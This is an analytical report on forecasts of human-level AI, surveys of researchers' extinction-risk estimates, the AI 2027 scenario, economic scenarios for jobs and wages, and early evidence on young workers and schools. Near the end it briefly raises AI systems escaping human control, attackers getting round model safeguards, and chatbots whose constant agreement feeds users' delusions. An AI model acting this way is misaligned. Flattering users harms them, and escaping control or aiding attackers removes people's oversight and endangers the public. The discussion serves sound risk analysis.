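AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads, has run four surveys since 2016 of people who publish in leading AI journals and conferences. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported the 2023 round, in which 2,778 researchers took part. AI Impacts asked some of them when "high-level machine intelligence" would exist, meaning that machines without human help could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked the others when every occupation would be fully automatable, as *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains. The combined forecasts were very different:

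| Milestone | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2027 | 2047 |
| Every occupation is fully automatable | 2037 | 2116 |

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. Full automation therefore shouldn't come later than high-level machine intelligence, yet the researchers predicted it would come 69 years later. AI Impacts randomly chose which researchers got each question, so the two groups should have had similar opinions, and the wording must have produced most of the gap.

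One likely reason is that people picture different things. "Every task" may suggest work AI models already do, such as writing or programming. The people who forecast full automation had first considered particular occupations, including surgeon, and it is easy to think of reasons a machine couldn't replace a surgeon. It is unclear which date, if either, reflects the researchers' real opinion, and many may not have had a settled one.

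The forecast dates can also change a lot between surveys. Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, reported that the forecast for high-level machine intelligence had shifted only from 2061 to 2059 in six years. Fourteen months later, after the release of ChatGPT, that forecast was more than a decade earlier, and the one for full automation had moved from 2164 to 2116. These surveys seem to be good evidence that researchers now expect human-level AI sooner than they used to, but poor evidence of the year it will arrive.

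### How worried researchers are, and who answers

AI Impacts also asks researchers how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. In 2023, the 1,321 people who got the most general version of this question gave a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is higher because a minority gave very high estimates. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of researchers gave such an outcome at least a 10% chance. Even so, about two-thirds thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, though nearly half of that group gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad one.

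The survey Alexander cites is AI Impacts' 2024 round, published in 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. Since over half of the researchers put the risk at 10% or more, the median must have been at least 10%, up from 5% for most versions of the question a year earlier. Wording could explain some of that rise, because one version already had a median of 10% in 2023. The answers also predate nearly all the AI systems that people now argue about.

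A common objection is that worried researchers are more likely to answer. Only about 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part, so the other 85% could easily change the result if they thought differently. Grace replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", that AI Impacts paid people to take part, and that about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Her best evidence comes from respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. They are unlikely to have joined out of concern about extinction, and their median estimate was also 5%.

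Organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard University asked a similar question of their self-selected audience before the talks began, and the median answer was between 40% and 60%. If people like these had dominated the AI Impacts survey, its median of 5% would be hard to explain.

Some researchers decline to take the survey for the opposite reason. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and chose not to answer. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective, and that some required people to assume that high-level machine intelligence would be built. Grace mentions a tiny informal poll in which about 10% of non-respondents had such reasons, but she doubts the figure and thinks the effect would be small even if it were right.

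The effect might not be so small, because ten per cent of the non-respondents is roughly 1,600 people. If they all put the risk near zero and joined the 2,778 who answered, the median would fall to what is now about the 20th percentile, which is probably below 5%. This is close to the worst case, since not everyone who dislikes a survey thinks the risk is zero. Even then, around a thousand published AI researchers would have put the risk at 10% or more. The survey is therefore strong evidence that serious concern is common in the field, but weaker evidence that the typical researcher puts the risk at 5%.

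Researchers at University College London used an open question instead, asking over 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes the answers as "a very different story" from a fixation on long-term existential threats. Grace points out that only 4% of the people contacted for that survey responded. The two results don't conflict in any case, because someone can worry most about misinformation and still think there is a 5% chance of catastrophe.

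*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. That is an opinion about policy, and a researcher could hold it without expecting human-level AI soon, because many people would consider a 5% risk of extinction reason enough to slow or stop.

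### A panel that can be checked

Most people who answer a survey never learn how accurate their forecasts were. In June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute started a panel in which it asks the same people new questions over time, many of which can be checked within a year or two. The panel includes AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters". Most of the superforecasters earned that name by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). They stayed accurate for several years, though the questions were mainly about geopolitics.

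*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June 2026, gives the panel's dates for an AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047.

The assumption makes these dates earlier than they would otherwise be. The superforecasters gave the milestone an 80% chance of arriving this century. Half of that 80% falls before 2047, which implies roughly a 40% chance by then and a 50% chance somewhat later.

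### Different dates for different machines

Some leading figures in the industry expect AGI much sooner. On 25 November 2026 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave a provisional 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Legg uses the term for an AI that can do the kinds of thinking people can typically do. Demis Hassabis, another co-founder, expects AGI within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026).

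| Who | What they are forecasting | When |
|---|---|---|
| Legg | AI that can do typical human thinking | 65% chance before 2028 |
| Hassabis | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Within 2–3 years |
| Superforecasters | AI that beats top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if this century |
| Panel of experts | The same | 2050, if this century |
| AI researchers (2023) | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply | 50% chance by 2047 |
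| AI researchers (2023) | Machines that could fully take over every occupation | 50% chance by 2116 |

Legg and the superforecasters could both be right, because they are forecasting different milestones. An AI that thinks about as well as a typical person would still be a poor barrister, but the panel's milestone requires it to beat nine out of ten barristers and nine out of ten people in every other desk job.

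The word "every" makes the panel's definition harder to meet. Suppose there were only ten such occupations, and AI had a 90% chance of mastering each by 2040, independently of the others. The chance that it would master all ten by then would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Real occupations aren't independent, because an improvement that helps with accounting probably helps with tax law too, but AI still wouldn't meet the definition until it mastered the hardest occupation. It could change most office work long before then.

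Different definitions don't fully explain why the forecasts differ. Hassabis's definition is demanding. He has proposed testing whether an AI that knew only what people knew in 1911 could work out general relativity, which few 90th-percentile professionals could do. Yet his date is about two decades earlier than the panel's. He may know more about what is coming, since he can see models that outsiders can't, but he also runs a company that benefits when people believe such AI is close. The panel answered in April and May, before the rapid gains of the autumn, so its members might now give earlier dates.

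### Extending a trend

The trend that forecasters use most is METR's time horizon, which had reached about a working week, or 40 hours, by November 2026. A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is 50 times as long. That takes between five and six doublings, because 2⁵ is 32 and 2⁶ is 64. How long this would take depends on which of METR's growth rates continues:

| Time for the horizon to double | When it reaches a working year |
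|---|---|
| 3.6 months (recent models) | Mid-2028 |
| 165 days (original tasks, since 2023) | Mid-2029 |
| 196 days (original tasks, whole record) | Late 2029 |

The dates are close together because exponential growth at any of these rates lengthens the time horizon quickly. But the trend may not continue, and nobody knows how long a time horizon would indicate human-level AI. A model that could complete, half the time, checkable programming tasks that would take a person a year might still be unable to manage a small office.

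The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that Daniel Kokotajlo helped to set up, tries to connect the trend to a more meaningful milestone, the arrival of an "Automated Coder". This is AI so good that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The project's model used METR's measurements to estimate how much computing power and algorithmic progress such an AI would need. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that the project's forecasts moved slightly earlier in mid-2026. This approach makes the milestone clearer, but the forecasts still depend on a judgement about the length of task an Automated Coder would have to manage.

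### The AI 2027 scenario

Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others at the AI Futures Project had already published a much bolder forecast in April 2025. *AI 2027* is a detailed story of the next few years in which AI takes over all coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. A story this specific is almost certain to be wrong somewhere, but readers can check it as events unfold instead of waiting until 2047.

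In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), AI Futures Project graded its own predictions and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in the scenario. At that rate, the progress the scenario predicted for the 32 months from April 2025 to the end of 2027 would take about 49 months, until the spring of 2029. The group also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, which would push the date back further unless AI's contribution to research made up for it.

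The 65% figure depends on the averaging method. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* scored several kinds of prediction and combined the categories. Its longer version reports that giving each individual prediction equal weight gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but describes this as a worse measure. The grading was also done before METR's time horizons and the ARC-AGI-3 scores rose sharply in autumn 2026, so progress may since have partly caught up with the predictions.

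*AI 2027 Tracker*, an independent scorecard from April 2026, judged 27 of 53 predictions to be confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track, and only 4 to be clearly behind. Another 13 were "emerging", which leaves much room for interpretation, and the other 9 were about things that hadn't had time to happen. The tracker also found that some risks had appeared before AI reached the level of ability that was supposed to produce them.

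Forecasters at the company FutureSearch studied the models behind the scenario before it came out and thought its timeline was too fast. They expected research bottlenecks, commercial pressures and government intervention to slow progress. A year later, one of them wrote that many of the scenario's predictions seemed "scarily close" to reality. The scenario was too fast overall, but a better guide to 2025 and early 2026 than many people expected. It is too early to test its most important prediction, the jump from automated coding to superintelligence within a year.

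### Mistakes in both directions

People have been predicting human-level AI too early since the field began. Herbert Simon, one of its founders, wrote in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man could do within twenty years. Failed forecasts like his are a good reason to distrust Hassabis's forecast of two to three years.

In the past few years, though, forecasters have more often underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) compared earlier forecasts with the scores AI had reached by June 2025 on three benchmarks, covering mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Experts had given those scores chances of only 21%, 25% and 44%, and superforecasters had given them even lower chances. In early 2025, AI also passed an important biosecurity threshold that most experts hadn't expected it to reach until 2030.

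Progress in mathematics also surprised many experts. In a 2025 survey, a quarter of experts gave AI no more than about a 30% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). Claude, with Levent Alpöge's guidance, proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, more than thirteen years before that deadline. One event can't prove a 30% forecast wrong, but it should count in favour of the quarter of experts who gave at least 81%.

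The panel's forecasts from the spring of 2026 may already be out of date. At that time, AI could complete software tasks that take people about 1.5 hours with 80% success. Experts, superforecasters and the public all expected this 80% horizon to reach between 3 and 4 hours by the end of the year. Experts expected it to reach 8 hours by 2030, superforecasters by 2028 and the public by 2037. On the simple success curve for time horizons, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, so a 50% horizon of 40 hours would mean an 80% horizon of 10 hours, already more than experts expected by 2030. Even if the fraction were only a tenth, the 80% horizon would be 4 hours, the top of the range expected by the end of the year. The comparison is rough because METR had changed its set of tasks by November, but it suggests that all three groups were too cautious.

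Revenue is harder to predict. A June 2026 scorecard of *Situational Awareness*, a set of forecasts that the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in 2024, rated AI revenue as well behind his rough projection of $100 billion a year. It put Anthropic's revenue at $19–20 billion a year. By the third quarter, Anthropic's revenue had reached an annual rate of $68 billion, so the assessment was outdated within months. Aschenbrenner's prediction of AGI by 2027 is still open.

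Year-ahead forecasts are easier to grade, and even these are often wrong. The State of AI Report, an annual review run by investors, has graded 69 of its own predictions since 2018, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Getting about half right isn't necessarily bad, because safe predictions would be useless. But the panel has the harder task of forecasting twenty years ahead.

Individual forecasters also tend to change their minds together. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* tracks several well-known forecasters. In 2023 and 2024, they moved their dates earlier. Almost all who changed their dates in 2025 moved them later, and everyone who changed them between January and April 2026 moved them earlier again. A forecaster who expects to move a date earlier next month should do it now, so the direction of the next revision should be hard to predict. Swings like these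 suggest that forecasters give the latest models too much weight or pay too much attention to one another, though they may just reflect the order in which the news arrived.

The recent errors are a reason to move the panel's dates earlier, at least for computer work that can be checked automatically. They are much weaker evidence about when AI will master every occupation, because no forecast of that can be checked yet. An expert who underestimated AI's progress in mathematics may still be right that it will take decades to master some jobs. It seems reasonable to take AGI before 2030 seriously without counting on it, particularly in one of its weaker senses, and to allow that the strongest versions may take until the middle of the century or longer.

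These dates also depend on what people decide to do. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a plan to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. The project's researchers don't think superintelligence can be prevented, but they want the world to be ready when it comes. If governments adopted such a plan, a forecast of 2029 could turn out wrong even if its author had judged the technology correctly.

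## What would it do to jobs, incomes and daily life?

Economists often use the same theory to forecast AI's effects but reach very different results. Some expect AI to add about 1% to the economy over several years. Others describe a scenario in which the economy could grow by 15% a year while nearly one in five office and professional workers is unemployed. They disagree mainly about how much AI will be able to do and how quickly people will use it.

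### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Economists usually treat a job as a bundle of tasks. A translator, for instance, drafts translations and checks them. AI can do a task outright, which economists call automation, or help a person do it faster, which they call augmentation. Automation displaces workers, because a firm needs fewer hours of labour for the same output. New tasks, such as supervising the AI, can offset some of that loss. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo that new tasks in the United States roughly kept pace with automated ones from 1947 to 1987, but made up for only about half of them from 1987 to 2017.

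Suppose that a document takes a translator eight hours, six to draft and two to check, and that clients pay $400 for it. The translator earns $400 a day. Then AI becomes able to write the draft for $10, so the translator can check four documents a day. Competition pushes the price down to $150, and the translator now earns

4 × ($150 − $10) = $560

Clients pay less than half as much per document, yet the translator earns 40% more because checking is still scarce. But each translator now handles four times as many documents. If the lower price only doubles demand, the market needs half as many translators, and those without work may undercut the rest.

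Now suppose that AI learns to check documents too, also for $10. The price falls to $20. A translator who still checked four drafts a day would earn

4 × ($20 − $10) = $40

A translator replaced by AI can look for other work as long as people can do some things more cheaply than machines. If machines could do everything more cheaply, wages could not rise above the cost of having a machine do the same work. People might still find work if chips were so scarce that their owners kept them for the most valuable uses, or if customers preferred a human nurse or musician, but neither would guarantee a decent income. Anthropic (2026) cites economic models in which output doubles and wages collapse.

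Real jobs are harder to divide into tasks than this example suggests. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would clearly outperform them within five years. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan pointed out in a World Bank talk, *AI as Normal Technology*, that demand for radiologists is now expected to grow for decades. He suspects that a job may be more than a set of tasks.

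### From a small boost to 15% growth

Korinek and his co-authors wrote their paper for the Anthropic Institute, and Anthropic has an obvious interest in the subject. They attach no probabilities to their three scenarios and don't call them predictions. "Cognitive" jobs here are those in management, the professions, sales and offices, held by 62% of American workers. GDP is the value of everything the economy produces.

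| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on those tasks | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of them fully automated | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Cognitive wages, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
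| Other wages, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Three assumptions produce most of the difference in growth. Let *m* be the share of tasks AI can do, *d* the share of occasions on which people use it for them, and *a* the productivity gain when they do, written as a natural logarithm. Labour earns about 60% of national income, so the gain in productivity across the economy is roughly

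0.6 × m × d × a

In the modest scenario this is 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.30, or 0.7%. In the extreme one it is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.80, or about 14%. Each extreme assumption is at most three times the modest one, but together they make the result twenty times as large. GDP rises by more than productivity because firms respond by investing more in data centres and other equipment.

Acemoglu's own forecast uses similar arithmetic. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he estimated that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. He assumed that AI could affect about 20% of tasks, that firms would find it profitable for 23% of those, and that it would cut their cost by about 14%:

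0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066

That last number is based on savings found in early experiments with chatbots, and it now looks low, at least for programming. His assumption that firms would use AI for only a small part of what it can do has held up better.

Amodei is far more optimistic about growth and more pessimistic about jobs. At Davos in January 2026, he projected GDP growth of 5–10% alongside unemployment of 10–20%, according to AI Coachella Valley's *Anthropic CEO Warns of 10–20% Unemployment Alongside GDP Growth at Davos* (2026). That month, he also wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that "powerful AI" could be as little as one or two years away. His growth figures fall between the substantial and extreme scenarios, but unemployment reaches only 11.9% in the extreme one. He therefore seems to expect more job losses for a given amount of growth than his own company's economists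 do. Slow wage adjustment could produce this. In the extreme scenario, if cognitive wages fall very slowly, firms cut more jobs instead, and unemployment among cognitive workers rises from 18% to 24%.

Even very fast growth might not raise workers' total income. In the extreme scenario, GDP ends up 32% higher than it would have been without AI, but labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%. Workers as a group therefore earn about what they would have earned anyway (0.45 × 1.32 ≈ 0.60), and the whole gain goes to the owners of capital. Electricians and care workers do well because their labour becomes scarce, but this assumes that robots don't improve much by 2030. Average wages also depend on how quickly companies can add equipment. Korinek and colleagues find that in the extreme scenario they are 9.7% higher than without AI under the main assumption, but 9.2% lower if the supply of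 capital responds much less.

They also leave out most of the feedback from AI speeding up AI research, so an intelligence explosion can't happen in any of their scenarios, and they consider their estimates of AI's effect on innovation a lower bound.

### The case for slow change

Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor make the best-known argument that AI will spread slowly. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they expect AI to transform the economy and society over decades. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and they reject treating it as a separate, possibly superintelligent species. The label doesn't imply that AI is unimportant, since they also apply it to electricity and the internet.

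Their argument depends on how an invention reaches ordinary life. They divide the process into stages, each with its own obstacles.

| Stage | What happens | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers find new methods, such as large language models | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Innovation | Companies build products, such as an AI code editor | A model that can do something may not do it reliably |
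| Early adoption | People and firms start using the products | Users need time to learn, and mistakes can be dangerous |
| Adaptation | Organisations, laws and customs change to suit the technology | Many people have to agree on the changes |

Faster progress at one stage doesn't remove the obstacles at the next. The electric dynamo dates from the 1870s, but DeLong recounts in *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology* that factories took nearly half a century to reorganise around electricity. At first many owners replaced a central steam engine with a central electric motor. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory floor.

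The later stages can also hold back the earlier ones. The AI program AlphaZero taught itself chess in hours, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers needed experience on real roads and had to expand their tests carefully to avoid killing people. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays wherever AI has to learn from patients, customers or organisations.

They also distinguish between having access to AI and using it much. In August 2024, about 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5–3.5% of all working hours. In their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they add that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered reasoning models, fewer than 1% of its users used one on a given day. They expect slow effects even if AI's abilities improve quickly.

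Programming is a good test of this, because the models are very capable, programmers adopted them early and few regulations limit their use. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, divide the work into deciding what to build, building it, and delivering something the team can answer for. They cite research on 100,000 developers in which AI agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more software releases. AI had sped up the building, but people still had to do most of the deciding and checking.

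### The case for fast change

The AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario, thinks Narayanan and Kapoor pay too much attention to cautious institutions. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* contrasts two ways for AI to enter medicine. A hospital that wants software to predict sepsis has to hold meetings, spend millions, connect the software to its systems and train its doctors, but a doctor who wants a second opinion can just open a chatbot. General-purpose AI fits into existing work much as a human assistant does, so the boldest users may determine how quickly it spreads.

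The evidence on doctors shows how hard it is to measure AI use at work. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The surveys evidently asked different questions or reached different doctors, and neither measured how often AI changed a patient's treatment.

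AI agents are a reason to expect faster adoption. An agent that can use ordinary office programs doesn't need a special product for every task, and it may be able to read a firm's manuals and connect itself to the firm's data. This could greatly shorten the innovation and early adoption stages, but it would do less to settle who is liable for mistakes or to speed up changes in the law.

The AI Futures Project also thinks that only a few adopters matter much: AI companies, governments and armed forces. If AI companies used their own systems to build superintelligence, those systems could help overcome the remaining obstacles. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that better technical design can't remove obstacles outside the technology, though they concede they are more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement succeeds. Their argument seems the better guide to hospitals, courts and most firms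 over the next few years. It is much weaker for AI companies, which know the technology well and face few rules about using it in their own research.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

If AI is displacing people, the effect should appear early among young workers in jobs that AI can partly do. Erik Brynjolfsson and his colleagues at Stanford tested this with records from ADP, which handles payroll for one in six American workers, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026). They ranked occupations by how much AI could speed up their tasks, then followed workers aged 22 to 25 from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

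By June 2026, employment among young workers had fallen by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grown by about 10% in the rest. Employment in the exposed group was therefore about 19% below the level it would have reached had it kept pace with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). This gap had been 15% in July 2025, according to *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). It came mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, and appeared mostly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and there was no sign of economy-wide job losses.

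The timing of the decline is disputed. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, used unemployment insurance records and found that the risk of unemployment in exposed occupations began rising in early 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, and then levelled off. The rise closely followed interest rates, and once the researchers accounted for them, exposure to AI after ChatGPT's release explained almost nothing more.

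Interest rates can't easily explain everything, though. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that the gap was still widening in mid-2026, long after rates had peaked, and that it remains when they control for how sensitive firms are to rates. Unemployment insurance records tend to miss graduates who have never had a job, so Frank and colleagues also examined more than 10 million LinkedIn profiles. They found that graduates from 2021 onwards were less likely than earlier ones to enter exposed jobs, and that this gap also began to open before ChatGPT. Something other than ChatGPT must have started the decline, but AI could still have made it worse later.

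Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, used government data to compare the recent decline with earlier ones. They measured how much young workers' employment in exposed industries had fallen behind that in other industries, then subtracted the same figure for older workers. This gave a relative decline of about 16%. The same calculation gives between 15% and 18% for the periods after the recessions that began in 2001 and 2007, when chatbots could not have been the cause. In those recessions, older workers' employment in exposed industries also fell, which doesn't seem to have happened this time. A separate household survey gives a decline of 12%, or 2% with a different method of averaging, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

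Humlum and Vestergaard's (2026) Danish study, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, comes closest to observing AI use directly. It surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 highly exposed occupations and linked their answers to official records up to December 2024. It found no effect on earnings or hours, and ruled out any larger than 2%. But employers had reorganised tasks, and some workers now produced content with AI or supervised its work. The records end before the much more capable agents of 2026, and surveys of people with jobs may miss those whom firms never hired.

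AI has probably made it somewhat harder for young people to start certain careers, but nobody has reliably separated its effect from the effects of interest rates and heavy hiring during the pandemic.

Company announcements are poor evidence of whether AI is causing layoffs. New York State added a box about AI to its mandatory notices of mass layoffs in March 2025, and by late May 2026 only Nespresso had ticked it, in a notice covering 46 of about 25,000 laid-off workers. Some companies may have preferred not to tick the box, but others blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a survey of more than 1,000 executives in which 21% had made large staff cuts because of what they expected AI to do, and only 2% because of AI they were already using.

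### Why the measured effects are small

A quarter of US businesses now use AI, up from 18% in late 2025, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60%. In the third quarter of 2026, 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily, according to Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026). In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported any effect from AI on operating profit, a share no higher than before.

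Korinek and colleagues' formula shows why such use has little effect on national statistics. They estimate that by mid-2026 people were using AI for tasks that make up 14% of work, but on only about 10% of the occasions when those tasks came up. With their lowest estimate of the gain per task, the boost to productivity is

0.6 × 0.14 × 0.10 × 0.30 ≈ 0.25%

That is about six or seven weeks of ordinary economic growth, which would be very hard to detect. A model that could prove the Riemann hypothesis would add almost nothing to this figure until firms used it for much more of their work.

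Some gains also never become output. If both sides in a lawsuit use AI to write twice as many pages, the lawyers look more productive but nobody is better off. Other gains don't count as output, because GDP mostly leaves out what people do with AI at home.

The three scenarios barely differ until after 2027, so the small effects seen so far don't favour the modest scenario over the extreme one. Korinek expects the next year or two to show how quickly AI's abilities, its use and the resulting gains are growing, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026).

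### Students and schools

Undergraduate enrolment in US computer and information science programmes fell by more than 12% in autumn 2026, while total undergraduate enrolment rose slightly, according to Business Standard's *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (2026). Over two years, these programmes lost 18% of their undergraduates and 27% of their graduate students. Press reports attribute the decline to AI and the loss of entry-level programming jobs. Visa rules may also have contributed to the graduate decline, because those programmes depend heavily on foreign students.

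Some of these students may be overreacting. Federal Reserve economists cited by Narayanan and Kapoor find that the number of software engineers is still growing, though about three percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. Frank and colleagues found that graduates whose courses covered more of the skills AI affects had shorter job searches after ChatGPT's release. But most of those graduates had started work by 2024, and a student who enrols now will graduate around 2030, when the three scenarios differ greatly from one another.

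Schools have even less evidence to guide their decisions about AI. In September 2026 New York City banned elementary and middle school students from using generative AI, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students (Education Week, *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?*, 2026). Two months later, a Stanford review of 1,686 papers on AI in education found only 52 that could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI explained things or gave them practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently (Education Week, *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning? The Answer Isn't So Simple*, 2026). This is a reason to stop students from having chatbots do their homework, but there is too little evidence to justify either banning AI tutoring or rushing to introduce it.

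Narayanan and Kapoor note that few people foresaw how many users would turn to chatbots for companionship, or that a chatbot's constant agreement could feed a user's delusions. But the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections had not materialised when they wrote in 2025.

### AI in the 2026 elections

AI was a campaign issue in the US midterm elections of November 2026. Candidates of both parties talked about job losses, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills that they blamed on data centres, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI*. Data centres can raise other customers' bills if a utility builds new power plants and lines for them and spreads the cost across all its customers.

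Democrats won both houses of Congress, but AI doesn't seem to have decided many elections. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) found that it had mattered mainly in some local races and ballot measures. Campaign groups funded by the AI industry did poorly, and groups that favour stricter safety rules did well.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argues that AI companies should cover any increase in electricity prices they cause, which Anthropic has promised to do. He also thinks hostility to data centres comes largely from wider economic fears. He may be partly right, but people whose electricity bills rise also have good reason to be annoyed about that.

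### Proposed remedies

Amodei suggests several ways to protect workers. Each makes sense only if certain things turn out to be true.

| Remedy | What it does | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Training and job matching | Helps people move to new occupations | AI won't soon take the new jobs too |
| Wage insurance | Makes up part of the loss when someone takes a lower-paid job | There are enough jobs, but some pay less |
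| Tax incentives to keep staff | Rewards employers that avoid layoffs | Delaying job losses gives people time to adapt |
| Universal basic income | Pays everyone a regular sum | Demand for labour falls for good, and governments can tax the gains |
| Universal capital accounts | Gives everyone a share in investments | The gains go to capital, including the investments in the accounts |

Firms have mainly cut back on hiring young people, who seem to be the group most affected so far. Incentives to keep staff would do little for them, but a subsidy for hiring them might help more. Narayanan would rather spread AI's benefits faster, and recommends investing in things that become more valuable as automation increases, such as training, open data and energy supply. This approach assumes that change will be slow enough for people to adapt, and that they will still have useful work to do.

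Governments could afford large transfers if growth were very fast. Korinek and colleagues calculate that in the extreme scenario, a transfer of about 9% of GDP, roughly what the United States spends on Social Security and Medicare together, would restore cognitive workers' lost income and still leave everyone else more than 20% better off. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told NPR that policymakers "should get ready to spend" (*A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy*, 2026). But governments have rarely compensated people on this scale, and most of the American regions that lost jobs to Chinese imports never received such compensation. Payments also would not replace the purpose many people find in their work, which Amodei considers the more important problem.

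Compensating workers would be hardest if AI replaced many of them while being only slightly better or cheaper than they were. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such inventions "so-so technologies". Workers could lose a great deal while the economy gained little, and making up their losses would use up most of that gain.

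## How could it lead to catastrophe or loss of human control?

People who warn of an AI catastrophe usually mean irreversible harm, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of control over the future. This could happen if people used AI as a weapon, if AI systems escaped human control, or if people handed over so many decisions to AI that their own wishes stopped mattering. Each of these would take several steps, so the case for worrying about it is only as strong as the case for its least plausible step.

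### Misuse

Capable AI lowers the skill needed for a cyberattack or a biological weapon. For this to end in catastrophe, four things would have to happen:

1. An AI model can do work that used to require an expert.
2. Someone who wants to cause mass harm gets hold of the model and gets round its safeguards.
3. With its help, they carry out an attack on a catastrophic scale. *(Weakest link)*
4. Defenders fail to stop or contain the attack in time.

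AI already does expert work in computer security. By mid-November, more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities had been recorded in 2026, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

Even with that steady share, the number of exploited flaws grows as more flaws are recorded. A share of 1.4% is about 1,400 flaws out of 100,000, and fewer than 700 out of the 2025 total. But these flaws were in the software before anyone recorded them, and its makers can't fix a flaw they don't know about. If AI were helping attackers much more than defenders, the exploited share would probably have risen. It may still rise, since attackers have had little time to use the flaws recorded this autumn.

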